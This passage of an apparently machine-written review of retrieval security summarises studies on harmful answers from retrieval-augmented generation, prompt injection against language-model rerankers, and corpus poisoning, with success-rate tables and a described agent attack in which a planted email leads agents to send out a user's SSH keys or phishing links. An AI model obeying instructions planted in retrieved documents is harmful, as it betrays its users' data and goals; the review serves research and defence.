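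Keyword matching is a simpler explanation. A model wrote each detailed query from the passage itself, and the published examples repeat many of the passage's terms. A retriever that treats an instruction as a source of extra keywords, as most of those tested on FollowIR did, could do well here, and BM25 might too. Running BM25 and Contriever on the same 500 queries would settle much of this and take little compute.

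The published examples also describe only what a relevant document should contain. Instructions that exclude something are harder to follow. So the experiment supports the claim that a malicious user can search precisely, at least with Promptriever. It doesn't establish that instruction-following creates this danger, though that is plausible because Promptriever's training rewards this kind of discrimination between on-topic passages.

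### From a retrieved passage to a harmful answer

In most products, the retriever's results go to a generator, which can still refuse, rather than directly to the user. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested this safeguard by using NV-Embed to select up to ten passages for each AdvBench request and passing them to four generators. With ten passages, LlamaGuard flagged 67.12% of the responses from Llama3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, as harmful.

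The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. On average, 8.76 of the ten passages were harmful, and the prompt told the generators never to refuse. Harmful responses became more common when the team added passages, so retrieval contributed. But the 67% figure does not estimate the rate for an ordinary product, where the deployer writes the prompt and the corpus is mostly harmless.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven language models, with and without passages that BM25 had retrieved from Wikipedia, a more ordinary corpus. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without retrieval to 9.2% with it. The 9.2% is far below 67%, but the increase happened without an attacker's corpus or an instruction-following retriever.

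Harmful Wikipedia passages explain only part of the increase. When Llama-3-8B received only safe documents, 7.9% of its answers were still unsafe, so a model and documents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. An and colleagues suggest that a harmless passage on the topic may lead the model to draw on harmful information from its training. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a related loss of safety in agents that read web pages.

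*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests this explanation more directly. Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves instead of using a retriever, so a failed search could not make a generator look safe. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing at least part of the answer, with articles on the topic that did not contain the answer, and with random harmless articles. The table shows how often the responses contained the harmful information requested.

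| Generator | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles without the answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These percentages measure accuracy, but some accurate responses were harmless, such as descriptions of historical events. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore also had three safety models label each response, and counted it as unsafe if at least two labeled it unsafe. By that measure too, every generator was least safe when it had an article with the answer. The three models' labels agreed only moderately, so figures that rest on LlamaGuard alone, including the 67%, warrant some caution.

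The results for on-topic articles only partly support An and colleagues. Qwen gave clearly more unsafe responses with these articles than with no documents, and Phi gave slightly more. Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed near or below their usual levels. In one case, Qwen refused a weapons question when it had no documents. With on-topic articles, its response stated that the articles lacked the answer but still gave harmful advice.

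The prompts may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the generators to answer only from the supplied documents, or from their own knowledge if there were none. A model that follows the documents-only instruction has less opportunity to recall harmful information from its training, so the benchmark may understate the effect in products with looser prompts.

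The figures for random articles are low partly because the documents often lacked the information, and the models declined for that reason rather than because the request was harmful. Phi, for example, answered one violent question by saying that its documents were about gardening. A system with a poor retriever can pass a safety test for the same reason, then fail it when someone installs a better retriever.

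A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Let $r$ be the chance that the retriever returns a document with the answer, $a$ the generator's rate of harmful answers when it has that document, and $b$ its rate when it has only on-topic documents. The overall rate is then

$$H=ra+(1-r)b$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the table gives $a=0.413$ and $b=0.043$. If the retriever finds harmful passages as often as DPR did in its top five, $r$ is 0.34 and $H$ is about 17%. With LLM2Vec's 0.82, $H$ is about 35%. The estimated share of harmful answers roughly doubles with the same generator. However, the numbers come from different corpora and measure accurate answers instead of judged harm, so only the direction of the change deserves much weight.

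None of the generators in these experiments is a current frontier model, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Newer models may refuse more reliably, but they would have to do so with the answer already in their context, which safety tests without documents do not cover.

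## Can a document give orders to the system that ranks it?

A reranker based on a language model reads candidate documents in the same prompt as its instructions, so it may follow an instruction written in one of them. If it does, whoever wrote that document influences the ranking without having to make the document match the query better than others do.

Most of the chat models that researchers have tested as rerankers followed instructions planted in the documents in most trials. However, the experiments favour the attacker in several ways and used models from 2025 or earlier.

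### Replacing the task and redefining relevance

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two families of attack. In one, planted text replaces the ranking task. In the other, it redefines relevance, so the model still ranks documents but by the attacker's standard. Qian and colleagues consider the second more practical because, unlike the first, it doesn't require the attacker to know anything about how the system ranks.

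They attribute both to the way language models handle instructions. A model doesn't cleanly separate a document's content from instructions about the document, and it doesn't reliably follow its original instructions when others conflict with them. This explanation is an interpretation, because the experiments measure how often the attacks succeed and don't test which weakness is responsible.

Attacks that redefine relevance are hard to defend against in instruction-following rerankers because these rerankers are designed to accept new definitions of relevance. A planted sentence can have the same form as the developer's request for official documentation and differ only in who wrote it. Training a reranker to ignore every such sentence would make it ignore the developer's requests too, so it needs a reliable way to identify which part of its input a sentence came from.

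### Success rates in a replication

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments in February and extended them to more models. Its main queries and passages come from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning tracks, which use MS MARCO.

In each trial, the model first ranks a clean set of passages, two for pairwise ranking and four for setwise and listwise ranking. The team then adds the attack text to a passage that the model did not rank first and runs the model again on the same set. The attack succeeds if that passage now ranks first. The success rate therefore isn't inflated by passages that would have ranked first without the attack.

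The team ran 4,096 trials for each combination of model, ranking method, attack and dataset. Many of the trials share a query, so they carry less information than 4,096 unrelated searches. Still, results for the two years' queries were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.995. The table gives the success rates for the 2019 queries when the attack text was at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, relevance redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, relevance redefined | Listwise, task replaced | Listwise, relevance redefined |
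|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 30.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 22.1% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 42.5% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 54.9% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 55.4% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 92.8% | 99.4% |
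| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 54.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 40.4% | 99.8% |

Against GPT-4.1-mini, the only commercial model in the test, both attacks succeeded about 98–100% of the time in pairwise and setwise ranking. In listwise ranking, redefining relevance succeeded just as often, but replacing the task succeeded in only 40% of trials.

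The listwise results for replacing the task call for some caution. The original attack text for that setting contained an error that made models return invalid output, and Yin and colleagues corrected it after contacting Qian's team, so that column uses a different text from the others. The rates also leave out trials without a valid ranking, even though the deployer's search still failed in those trials. This setting produced many of them. Llama-3.3-70B returned a valid ranking in only 2,919 of the 4,096 trials.

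In pairwise and setwise ranking, the replication differed from the original by less than six percentage points on average. Results for individual small models varied more. For Qwen3-8B in setwise ranking, the attack that redefines relevance succeeded 61.7% of the time in the original and 83.8% in the replication, on the same data. Yin and colleagues suspect that subtle differences in the computing environment caused the gap. The figures near 100% are more dependable than those in the middle of the range.

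### Larger models were usually easier to steer

Both teams conclude that larger and more capable models are generally more vulnerable. The Gemma-3 family shows this most clearly. When the planted text replaced the task in pairwise ranking, the attack succeeded 15.6% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 61.2% against the 4-billion, 95.5% against the 12-billion and 99.1% against the 27-billion.

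Qwen3 is much less regular, so a deployer can't infer a model's vulnerability from its size alone. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the family's highest rate on the same test, 99.9%. When the text redefined relevance in pairwise ranking, the rate was 75% for that model, 3% for the 1.7-billion model, 8% for the 8-billion and 98% for the 14-billion.

Instruction-following may explain the general trend, since a model that is better at carrying out a ranking prompt may also be better at carrying out a planted one. But some of the small models' apparent resistance comes from being unable to do the ranking task at all. Attacks on Gemma-3-1B succeeded only about 8% of the time, but even without an attack it ranked documents much worse than plain BM25, and Yin and colleagues report that it failed to produce valid output.

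By contrast, Qian and colleagues found a larger model more resistant than a smaller one in a small test on real web pages. They took ten everyday queries, had Llama 3 models rerank Google's top ten pages for each, and inserted a redefinition of relevance into the page that had ranked last. Averaged over eleven wordings of the ranking prompt, that page rose 3.5 places with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.5 places with the 70-billion-parameter one.

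Ten queries are too few to overturn the main result, but the test is closer to real search than one using sets of four short passages. With the smaller model, the average rise varied from 2.1 to 4.7 places depending on the wording of the deployer's own prompt.

### An older family that held up

Nearly all current chat models, including those in the table, are decoder-only. They process text from left to right, so the representation of each word depends only on that word and the text before it. Google's Flan-T5 models use an older encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions and another part writes the output.

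The attacks mostly failed against Flan-T5. Yin and colleagues report average success rates across pairwise and setwise ranking of 3.2% for the 0.8-billion-parameter version and 3.3% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The averages exclude listwise ranking, where the models never produced a valid ranking, with or without an attack, so the 0% success rates there aren't evidence of robustness.

The paper's averages for the other models include listwise ranking, which makes the comparison uneven. With only pairwise and setwise ranking, the averages are 56% for Qwen3-1.7B and 46% for Gemma-3-4B, the two models closest in size to the larger Flan-T5. The gap is then slightly wider than in the published averages.

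Poor ranking alone explains why Gemma-3-1B resisted the attacks, but not why Flan-T5 did. Without an attack, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 ranked passages better than either of those two models.

Yin and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Flan-T5 reads in both directions, which may lead it to give less weight to text near the end of its input than left-to-right models do. Its original training, which involved filling in missing stretches of text, may also have made it better at detecting passages that don't fit their surroundings. But Flan-T5 also differs from the newer models in its age and instruction-tuning data. It may be less inclined to follow any unfamiliar instruction, which would fit its failure at listwise ranking. Researchers would have to train both designs on the same data and attack both to isolate the effect of architecture.

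Another change of architecture, to mixture-of-experts, made almost no difference. Attacks succeeded an average of 85% of the time against Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and 84% of the time against the conventional Qwen3-32B.

Earlier work also suggests that an encoder-decoder design isn't enough by itself to protect a reranker. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on monoT5, an encoder-decoder reranker that scores one passage at a time. The attacks added words related to monoT5's ranking prompt to documents, without tailoring them to any query. In the most effective setting for one mid-sized version, these words raised a document by an average of 64 places among 1,000 candidates. The same words barely helped against the largest version. Other types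 of neural ranker were generally less affected, and the attacks did not work on BM25.

The two results don't contradict each other, because isolated words are not orders and monoT5, unlike Flan-T5, was trained specifically for reranking. But Parry and colleagues show that a reranker can read text in both directions and still respond to words aimed at its prompt.

### How much damage to the ranking?

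Yin and colleagues also tested the attacks on full lists of results, since success rates in sets of four don't show how a whole ranking changes. They used BM25 to retrieve candidates for the 2019 queries and gave the top 100 to a setwise reranker. They inserted attack text into every candidate that human assessors had judged non-relevant and left the relevant ones unchanged. The table compares nDCG@10 without an attack to nDCG@10 under four conditions, in which text from each of the two attack families is placed at either the start or the end of the passage.

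| Reranker | No attack | Average under attack | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion) | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.673 | 0.406 | 0.283 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.173 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 0.249 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.716 | 0.244 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.737 | 0.149 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.144 | 0.074 |

BM25 with no reranker scored 0.506. Llama-3.3-70B improved on that considerably when the documents were clean, but under the worst attack it scored 0.074, much worse than using no reranker. Apart from the two Flan-T5 models, the only reranker that beat BM25 in any attack condition was Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.517 in one of them.

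This test is a worst case because an attacker would have to know which candidates are non-relevant and be able to edit all of them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are often unlikely in practice. The documents with attack text also compete with one another, so an attacker can't be sure that a particular document will rank first. The test shows how completely planted text can push out good evidence when every non-relevant candidate contains it, as might happen on a site where one party controls most of the pages.

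A single planted document does much less to this metric. Suppose ten equally relevant documents fill the top ten, and then an attacked document takes first place and pushes each of them down by one. The score becomes

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\sum_{i=2}^{10}1/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{10}1/\log_2(i+1)}=\frac{3.54}{4.54}\approx 0.78$$

With only one relevant document, it would be 0.63. Either loss is far smaller than Llama-3.3-70B's, but an attacker who wanted one document at the top has still succeeded. The success rate is therefore more informative for a lone attacker.

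The success rate applies to a single choice, but a document must win several to reach the top of a long list. The sorting algorithm in this test arranges the 100 candidates in a tree and has the model compare each document with up to three below it. A document that starts at the bottom must win four comparisons to come first. If the comparisons were independent, a 95% success rate in each would give it an 81% chance of first place, and a 73% rate would give it a 28% chance. The true chances should be somewhat higher, because a document that wins once is probably more likely to win again.

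### Where the text sits, and how long the document is

The replication found that an attack's position in the document often matters. In the full-ranking test, text at the end did significantly more damage than text at the start for 14 of the 15 models, by an average of 0.11 in nDCG@10. Qian and colleagues had concluded that the attacks work about equally well in both positions.

In pairwise ranking, most models were about equally vulnerable whether the injected text came at the start or the end of the document. Qwen3-32B was an exception. Redefining relevance succeeded 95% of the time with the text at the end and 58% with it at the start. Qian and colleagues describe the vulnerability as independent of position, but their appendix shows almost the same drop, from 95% to 59%. A deployer who tests a reranker with only one placement could get a misleadingly good result.

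Subject matter made less difference. Yin and colleagues repeated the tests on four specialised collections covering biomedicine, arguments, fact checking and encyclopedia entries. The models most vulnerable on general web passages were also the most vulnerable on these collections, with a correlation of 0.97. Results on public data should therefore be a reasonable guide to how models would compare on a company's own documents.

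Attacks succeeded most often on the encyclopedia entries, which average 50 words, and less often on the arguments, which average 292. Yin and colleagues suggest that planted text has more influence when it makes up more of the document. The fact-checking collection doesn't fit this explanation well, because its documents are shorter than the arguments but the attacks succeeded less often on them. The team attributes this to differences in how the collections grade relevance, but didn't test that separately.

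If the length explanation is right, it could partly account for the smaller effects on whole web pages. It would also matter for RAG systems, because they usually split long documents into short chunks before indexing them, and those chunks are closer in length to the passages on which the attacks worked best.

### Which models do these numbers describe?

Flan-T5 dates from 2022, and the other models in these experiments came out between 2024 and spring 2025. More recent benchmarks haven't tested newer models. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) compared 15 ways of manipulating rankings, but its language-model rankers were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini. No published study appears to test whether rerankers released in 2026 follow orders planted in documents.

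Qian's and Yin's teams prompted general-purpose models to rank documents, and did not test the commercial instruction-following rerankers described earlier. Such a reranker might be less likely to follow a planted order because it was trained on relevance judgements, or more likely because it was trained to follow detailed conditions. Yin and colleagues also left out pointwise ranking, because the attacks target comparisons between documents. Neither team reports what happens when planted text contradicts a specific condition in the deployer's prompt, such as "only official documentation".

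The nearest evidence on current models comes from a related task. *Nudge the Judge* (2026) tested ten applications in which a program acts on a model's judgement. Attacks flipped 60.7% of the decisions with GPT-5.6-Sol and the same share with Gemini-3.8-Flash. Across nine general-purpose models, the rates ranged from 50.7% to 66.8%. The rate was 79.8% with Jev, the study's main model, which other researchers have compared with leading rerankers.

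Newer models can therefore still be manipulated this way. The rates are lower than the 98–100% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the tasks and attacks differ, so the comparison doesn't show that models have improved.

Direct orders may also not be the most effective way to manipulate newer models. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as recommenders that read web pages. They found that plain claims about rankings generally worked better than orders.

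### Orders addressed to an embedding model

All of this concerns models that read a document together with the query. An instruction-following retriever usually encodes each document on its own, so when a document contains an order to rank it first, the retriever has no query or competing document to compare it with.

An order in a document can still change that document's vector. The same network usually encodes both queries and documents, and it has learned to respond to instructions in queries, so an order might move a document's vector further than ordinary text of the same length would. No published study appears to have tested this on instruction-trained embedding models specifically.

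Two studies come close. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) inserted query words and unrelated sentences into passages and misled five conventional embedding models, but the insertions weren't orders. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested documents with planted orders on a conventional embedding model, and about a third of those documents dropped out of its top ten.

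Orders in a document may be less useful against a bi-encoder than against a reranker. A reranker can follow the same order whatever the query is, but in a bi-encoder, an order that moves the document's vector closer to some queries moves it away from others. Suppose an order moves the forum post's vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). Its score for the developer's plain query, (0.8, 0.6), rises from 0.96 to 1.00, but its score for a query at (0, 1) falls from 0.80 to 0.60. This tradeoff doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker may care about only a few queries, and real queries don't point evenly in all directions.

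The missing experiment would require few resources. Researchers could encode the same passages with and without an order and compare their ranks under two similar retrievers, only one of which was trained on instructions. Weller and colleagues already trained such a pair for their work on Promptriever.

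## Can a planted document get itself retrieved without giving orders?

An embedding-based retriever can return a planted document that contains no instructions, as long as the document's vector is close enough to the query's. Attackers who know the exact query can nearly always achieve this, but they do much worse against most recent retrievers when they must cover thousands of queries they haven't seen.

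### The score to beat

Suppose a system returns the top $k$ documents. A planted document $p$ will be among them if

$$\cos(q,p)>\cos(q,d_{(k)})$$

where $d_{(k)}$ is the genuine document that ranked $k$-th before the attack. If the five best genuine documents score 0.96, 0.90, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.76, a planted one that scores 0.77 takes fifth place and pushes out the last of them. Nothing in the comparison depends on whether the document is true, useful or even readable.

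Gupta (2026) took this to an extreme in *NONSENSE*, using meaningless strings made mostly of punctuation and stray letters. Each was fitted to one known query but contained none of its words. Across 35 combinations of five retrievers and seven datasets, the strings scored higher on average than the best relevant passages in 32, and the median string ranked first in the corpus in 28. Random strings almost never outscored the relevant passages, so the high scores came from the fitting. A person would recognise the strings as junk, but the retriever only compares their vectors with the query's.

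### One query or thousands?

Early work on corpus poisoning tried both broad and targeted attacks. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues planted passages meant to surface for a broad mix of queries and found the Contriever retrievers highly susceptible, according to *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024). *PoisonedRAG* instead assumed that the attacker knows the question and wants a particular wrong answer. With five planted texts per question, its attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

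Xu and colleagues warn that headline rates from such different set-ups can't be ranked against one another. Of the 64 attack studies they reviewed, 33 assumed a fixed target that the attacker knew in advance.

A little geometry shows why this assumption matters. One vector can match one query exactly, but it can't be close to many queries that point in different directions. If $n$ queries all have cosine $\rho$ with one another, the lowest of a document's scores on them can't be higher than

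$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

The limit is 1 for a single query, about 0.80 for 100 queries on one subject ($\rho=0.64$), and only 0.33 for 100 queries on scattered subjects ($\rho=0.10$). Genuine documents have an advantage here because each needs to match only the few queries it is about. Planting more documents helps the attacker because each then has fewer queries to cover.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested one attack at three levels of attacker knowledge about the queries. The attack had full access to the weights of nine retrievers, and the corpus was MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. When the attacker knew the exact query, the planted passage consistently ranked first. When the attacker knew only the subject and had some sample queries, ten planted passages reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers. With a broad mix of unseen queries, even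 100 planted passages reached the top ten for only 5–20% of queries on most retrievers.

The team also calculated how well the attack would do if the attacker could choose its vectors directly, without having to find text that produces them. For queries on a known subject, the real attack achieved most of that success. The positions of the query and document vectors were therefore the main limit in this setting, and a better search for wording would have helped the attacker little.

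### Fifty documents among millions

Li and colleagues ran the broad version of the test on newer retrievers. Their attacker had full access to each model's weights and to the training queries of each dataset. The team planted 10 or 50 documents in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million, then ran test queries that the attack hadn't used. An attack counted as successful on a query if at least one planted document appeared in the top 20. The table gives the average success rates over five runs.

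| Retriever | Natural Questions, 10 planted | Natural Questions, 50 planted | MS MARCO, 50 planted | HotpotQA, 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8% | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3% | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| Linq | 4.5% | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 0.8% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
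| DIVER | 10.6% | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4% | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |

Results for Contriever don't predict well how other retrievers will behave. Contriever ranks documents by the dot product without scaling their vectors to length 1, so a planted document can score higher by having a longer vector as well as by matching the query's direction more closely. If the query vector has length 1, a planted document with length 2 and a cosine of 0.5 scores 1.0, beating a relevant document with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. Li and colleagues closely link Contriever's weakness to this lack of scaling. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found Contriever unusually vulnerable and criticise earlier studies for relying on it.

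The smaller percentages can still matter. Qwen3's 5.2% on Natural Questions is about 180 of 3,452 test questions. The 50 planted documents made up about 0.002% of the corpus, but on average each accounted for three or four questions the attacker had never seen.

Li and colleagues also took the documents made against each retriever and planted them in the corpora of the other seven. Every success rate was below 1%, even when the target was Contriever. This kind of attacker therefore needs access to the target model. The team did not test attackers who build an imitation of the target model and make documents against that, which could work much better.

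### One document for a known query

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report more alarming results in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. Their attacker can't see the retriever's weights or the rest of the corpus and can plant only one document per query. But the attacker knows the query and can use the embedding model to get vectors for any text, as any paying customer of a commercial model can.

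The planted text was an instruction to the generator to answer "Yes" to whatever the user had asked. Without tuning, it never reached the top five for any query in the 11 corpora tested. After the team tuned it to a particular query, it reached the top five almost every time in most of the corpora. The rate was lower on MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, but still typically exceeded 80% in the more favourable settings.

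The "never" applies to text that was unrelated to the query. A false document that answers the user's question may be retrieved without any tuning.

Chang and colleagues report results on 11 corpora and 8 embedding models but did not test every combination. They tested all 11 corpora with only one model, gte-modernbert-base, which has 139 million parameters and is not the 7-billion-parameter GTE in Li's table. All eight models were tested only on FiQA, a corpus of about 58,000 finance documents. On FiQA, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against seven of the models and 90% of the time against OpenAI's.

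All the rates in the cross-model part of this test are multiples of ten, which suggests that each was measured on only about ten queries. The results show that all eight models are vulnerable, but they aren't precise enough to separate a 90% rate from a 100% rate. For the commercial models, the attack cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per query.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Li and colleagues' attack reached the top 20 results for 5.2% of questions on Natural Questions, while Chang and colleagues' attack reached the top five for every query tested on FiQA.

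Most of the gap probably comes from what the attacker knew about the queries. Li's 50 documents had to cover thousands of unseen queries, while each of Chang's had to match one known query. Ben-Tov and Sharif's results support this explanation. They kept the attack and its access to the model the same, and its success still fell steeply as the queries became less predictable. When they tested a smaller Qwen3 embedding model with known queries, their attack put a planted passage in the top ten every time. With unseen queries on a known subject, the model was about as vulnerable as the average retriever in their main test.

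Li's attacker had the model's weights and still did worse than Chang's, which had only the vectors, so access to the model can't explain the gap. The cut-offs also favoured Li's attacker, because a place in the top 20 is easier to get than one in the top five. The two teams used different attacks and corpora, though, so we can't say exactly how much of the gap each factor explains.

The studies also disagree about whether a document made for one model works on another. Chang's documents reached the top five 61% of the time, averaged over the 56 pairs of different models, while those in Li's test reached the top 20 less than 1% of the time. In Chang's test, documents made for other models succeeded at least 60% of the time against the Qwen models but at most 30% of the time against OpenAI's.

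Knowing the query can't fully explain this difference, because Gupta's strings were also fitted to known queries and transferred poorly. Different models may respond in roughly the same way to ordinary words related to a query but not to meaningless strings, though none of these studies tested that directly.

Many workplace questions are predictable, such as how to claim travel expenses, but few attackers can predict the exact wording. Chang's agent tests suggest they may not need to, because the agents often reworded the user's question before searching and the tuned emails still reached the top five in 98–100% of trials. Ben-Tov and Sharif's middle case, in which the attacker knows the subject but not the wording, is probably the most realistic guide for most deployers.

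### Crowded subjects resist better

A large corpus offers little protection. Chang and colleagues found no relationship between the number of documents and the attack's success. The inequality at the start of this section explains why. A planted document only has to score higher than the $k$-th best genuine one, so millions of documents about other subjects make no difference.

Having several genuine documents close to the query helps protect against the attack. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of about 0.64, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, the average was about 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A company with only one page about an obscure product is therefore more exposed on that subject than on one covered by dozens of pages. Adding near-copies of a page would raise the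 score a planted document has to beat, but it would also fill the generator's input with repetition.

Competing passages make the attack harder but don't rule it out. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a mobile phone brand and added ten passages promoting it to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting real phones. Before tuning, the invented brand's passages reached the top ten for none of the shopping questions set aside for testing. After being tuned on other questions, they reached the top ten for 76% of the test questions, about the same rate as passages that mentioned the iPhone.

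### What a score of zero can show

GTE's 0.0% on all three datasets is the best result in Li's table, but it comes from only one attack. That attack searched an enormous range of possible texts, and its failure to find one that worked doesn't prove that none exists. Running thousands of test queries doesn't help much, because every query in a run is tested against the same 50 planted documents.

A low score can be misleading. Qwen3's rate on MS MARCO was only 0.3%, yet Chang's attack on a known query succeeded against it every time on FiQA. The GTE model scored zero, but neither Li nor Chang reports a known-query attack on it.

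Stronger attacks on unseen queries also exist. On a broad mix of queries, Ben-Tov and Sharif's own method reached the top ten for 5–20% of queries on most retrievers, while a method based on Zhong and colleagues' work did so for less than 6%. Li and colleagues used an attack from the same family as the weaker method.

GTE's result is harder to trust because no one has explained it. Li and colleagues found that, on MS MARCO, retrievers whose document vectors point in similar directions tended to be more vulnerable to poisoning. But they compared only seven models, and the pattern was less clear on the other datasets. They also made two modified versions of a small Qwen3 model, one with more spread-out vectors and one that reads text in both directions, as GTE does. Neither change consistently made the model more stable when queries were reworded, and they do not report poisoning tests on the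 modified models. GTE's developers haven't published enough about its training to explain the result.

A deployer can reasonably prefer GTE to Contriever on this evidence. It doesn't justify letting strangers add documents to the corpus unchecked.

### After the document gets through

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested how planted text without any orders affects answers. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, and added ten passages that described Potter in negative terms. They had already tuned the passages using queries from MS MARCO, and did not adjust them for the books or for the way the application splits documents. At least one passage reached the top three results for 65% of 20 test questions, compared with 5% for the same claims without tuning. GPT-4o-mini then gave a negative account of Potter in 35% of its answers, up from none.

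The gap between 65% and 35% shows that retrieval is only part of an attack. Chang and colleagues showed this even more clearly by testing agents with real emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and ten questions that one user might often ask. For each question, they planted a single email containing an order, then ran the test five times.

In one test, the tuned email contained an order to run a program that sent the attacker the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers). The email reached the top five every time. A single GPT-4o agent ran the program in 2–4% of trials, depending on how the team had tuned the email. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the rates were 72% and 80%, though the paper's abstract gives the higher figure as over 80%. With GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 22–26% for one agent and 36–42% for several.

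Chang and colleagues suggest that dividing the work among agents removed the context the model needed to recognize the danger. The agent that ran the program received it from another agent and saw neither the email nor the user's question. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and they also worded the order differently in the multi-agent test.

The same single GPT-4o agent followed some orders much more often than others. It sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92–98% of trials, but gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 2–16%. The tuned emails reached the top five in at least 98% of trials in both tests, so the difference arose after retrieval. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are not estimates for current models.

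Chang and colleagues also did not test systems with a reranker, a common safeguard, or hybrid systems that combine embeddings with keyword search. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing poisoning attacks lost much of their effect when the system split documents into chunks and reranked the results. An attack designed for those steps did consistently better, so chunking and reranking make poisoning harder but don't prevent it.

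### What instruction-following changes

None of these attacks depends on the retriever's ability to follow instructions. Contriever has no such ability and was by far the most vulnerable model in Li's test. Chang's planted emails did contain orders for the generator, but the retriever selected the emails because their vectors were close to the query's. Gupta's strings ranked highly even though they were meaningless. Training a retriever to ignore commands in documents would therefore not prevent these attacks.

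The six retrievers in Li's table that accept instructions were usually harder to poison than the two that don't. On MS MARCO, however, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which accept instructions, were more vulnerable than BGE-M3, which doesn't. The six are also much larger models with different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on instructions.

An instruction could also help in another way, by moving the query. In the developer's example, her request for official documentation lowered the score of a document placed exactly on her plain query from 1.00 to 0.80. An attacker who can guess the question but not the instruction would place the document at the wrong point. The document would still reach the generator if the system returned the top five results and fewer than five genuine documents scored above 0.80. A fixed instruction that a product adds to every query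 offers less protection, since an attacker may be able to learn it and tune the document to it. None of these studies reports a test in which the user adds an instruction that the attacker did not expect.

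## How can the retrieval stage be tested apart from the generator?

A wrong answer from a RAG system can look the same whichever stage caused it. Suppose the developer's agent cites the forum post instead of the official manual. The retriever may have missed the manual, or the reranker may have put it sixth when the generator reads only five documents. Or the generator may have received the manual and used the forum post anyway. Similarly, a low attack success rate doesn't show which stage stopped the attacks.

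### Why the final answer is a poor guide

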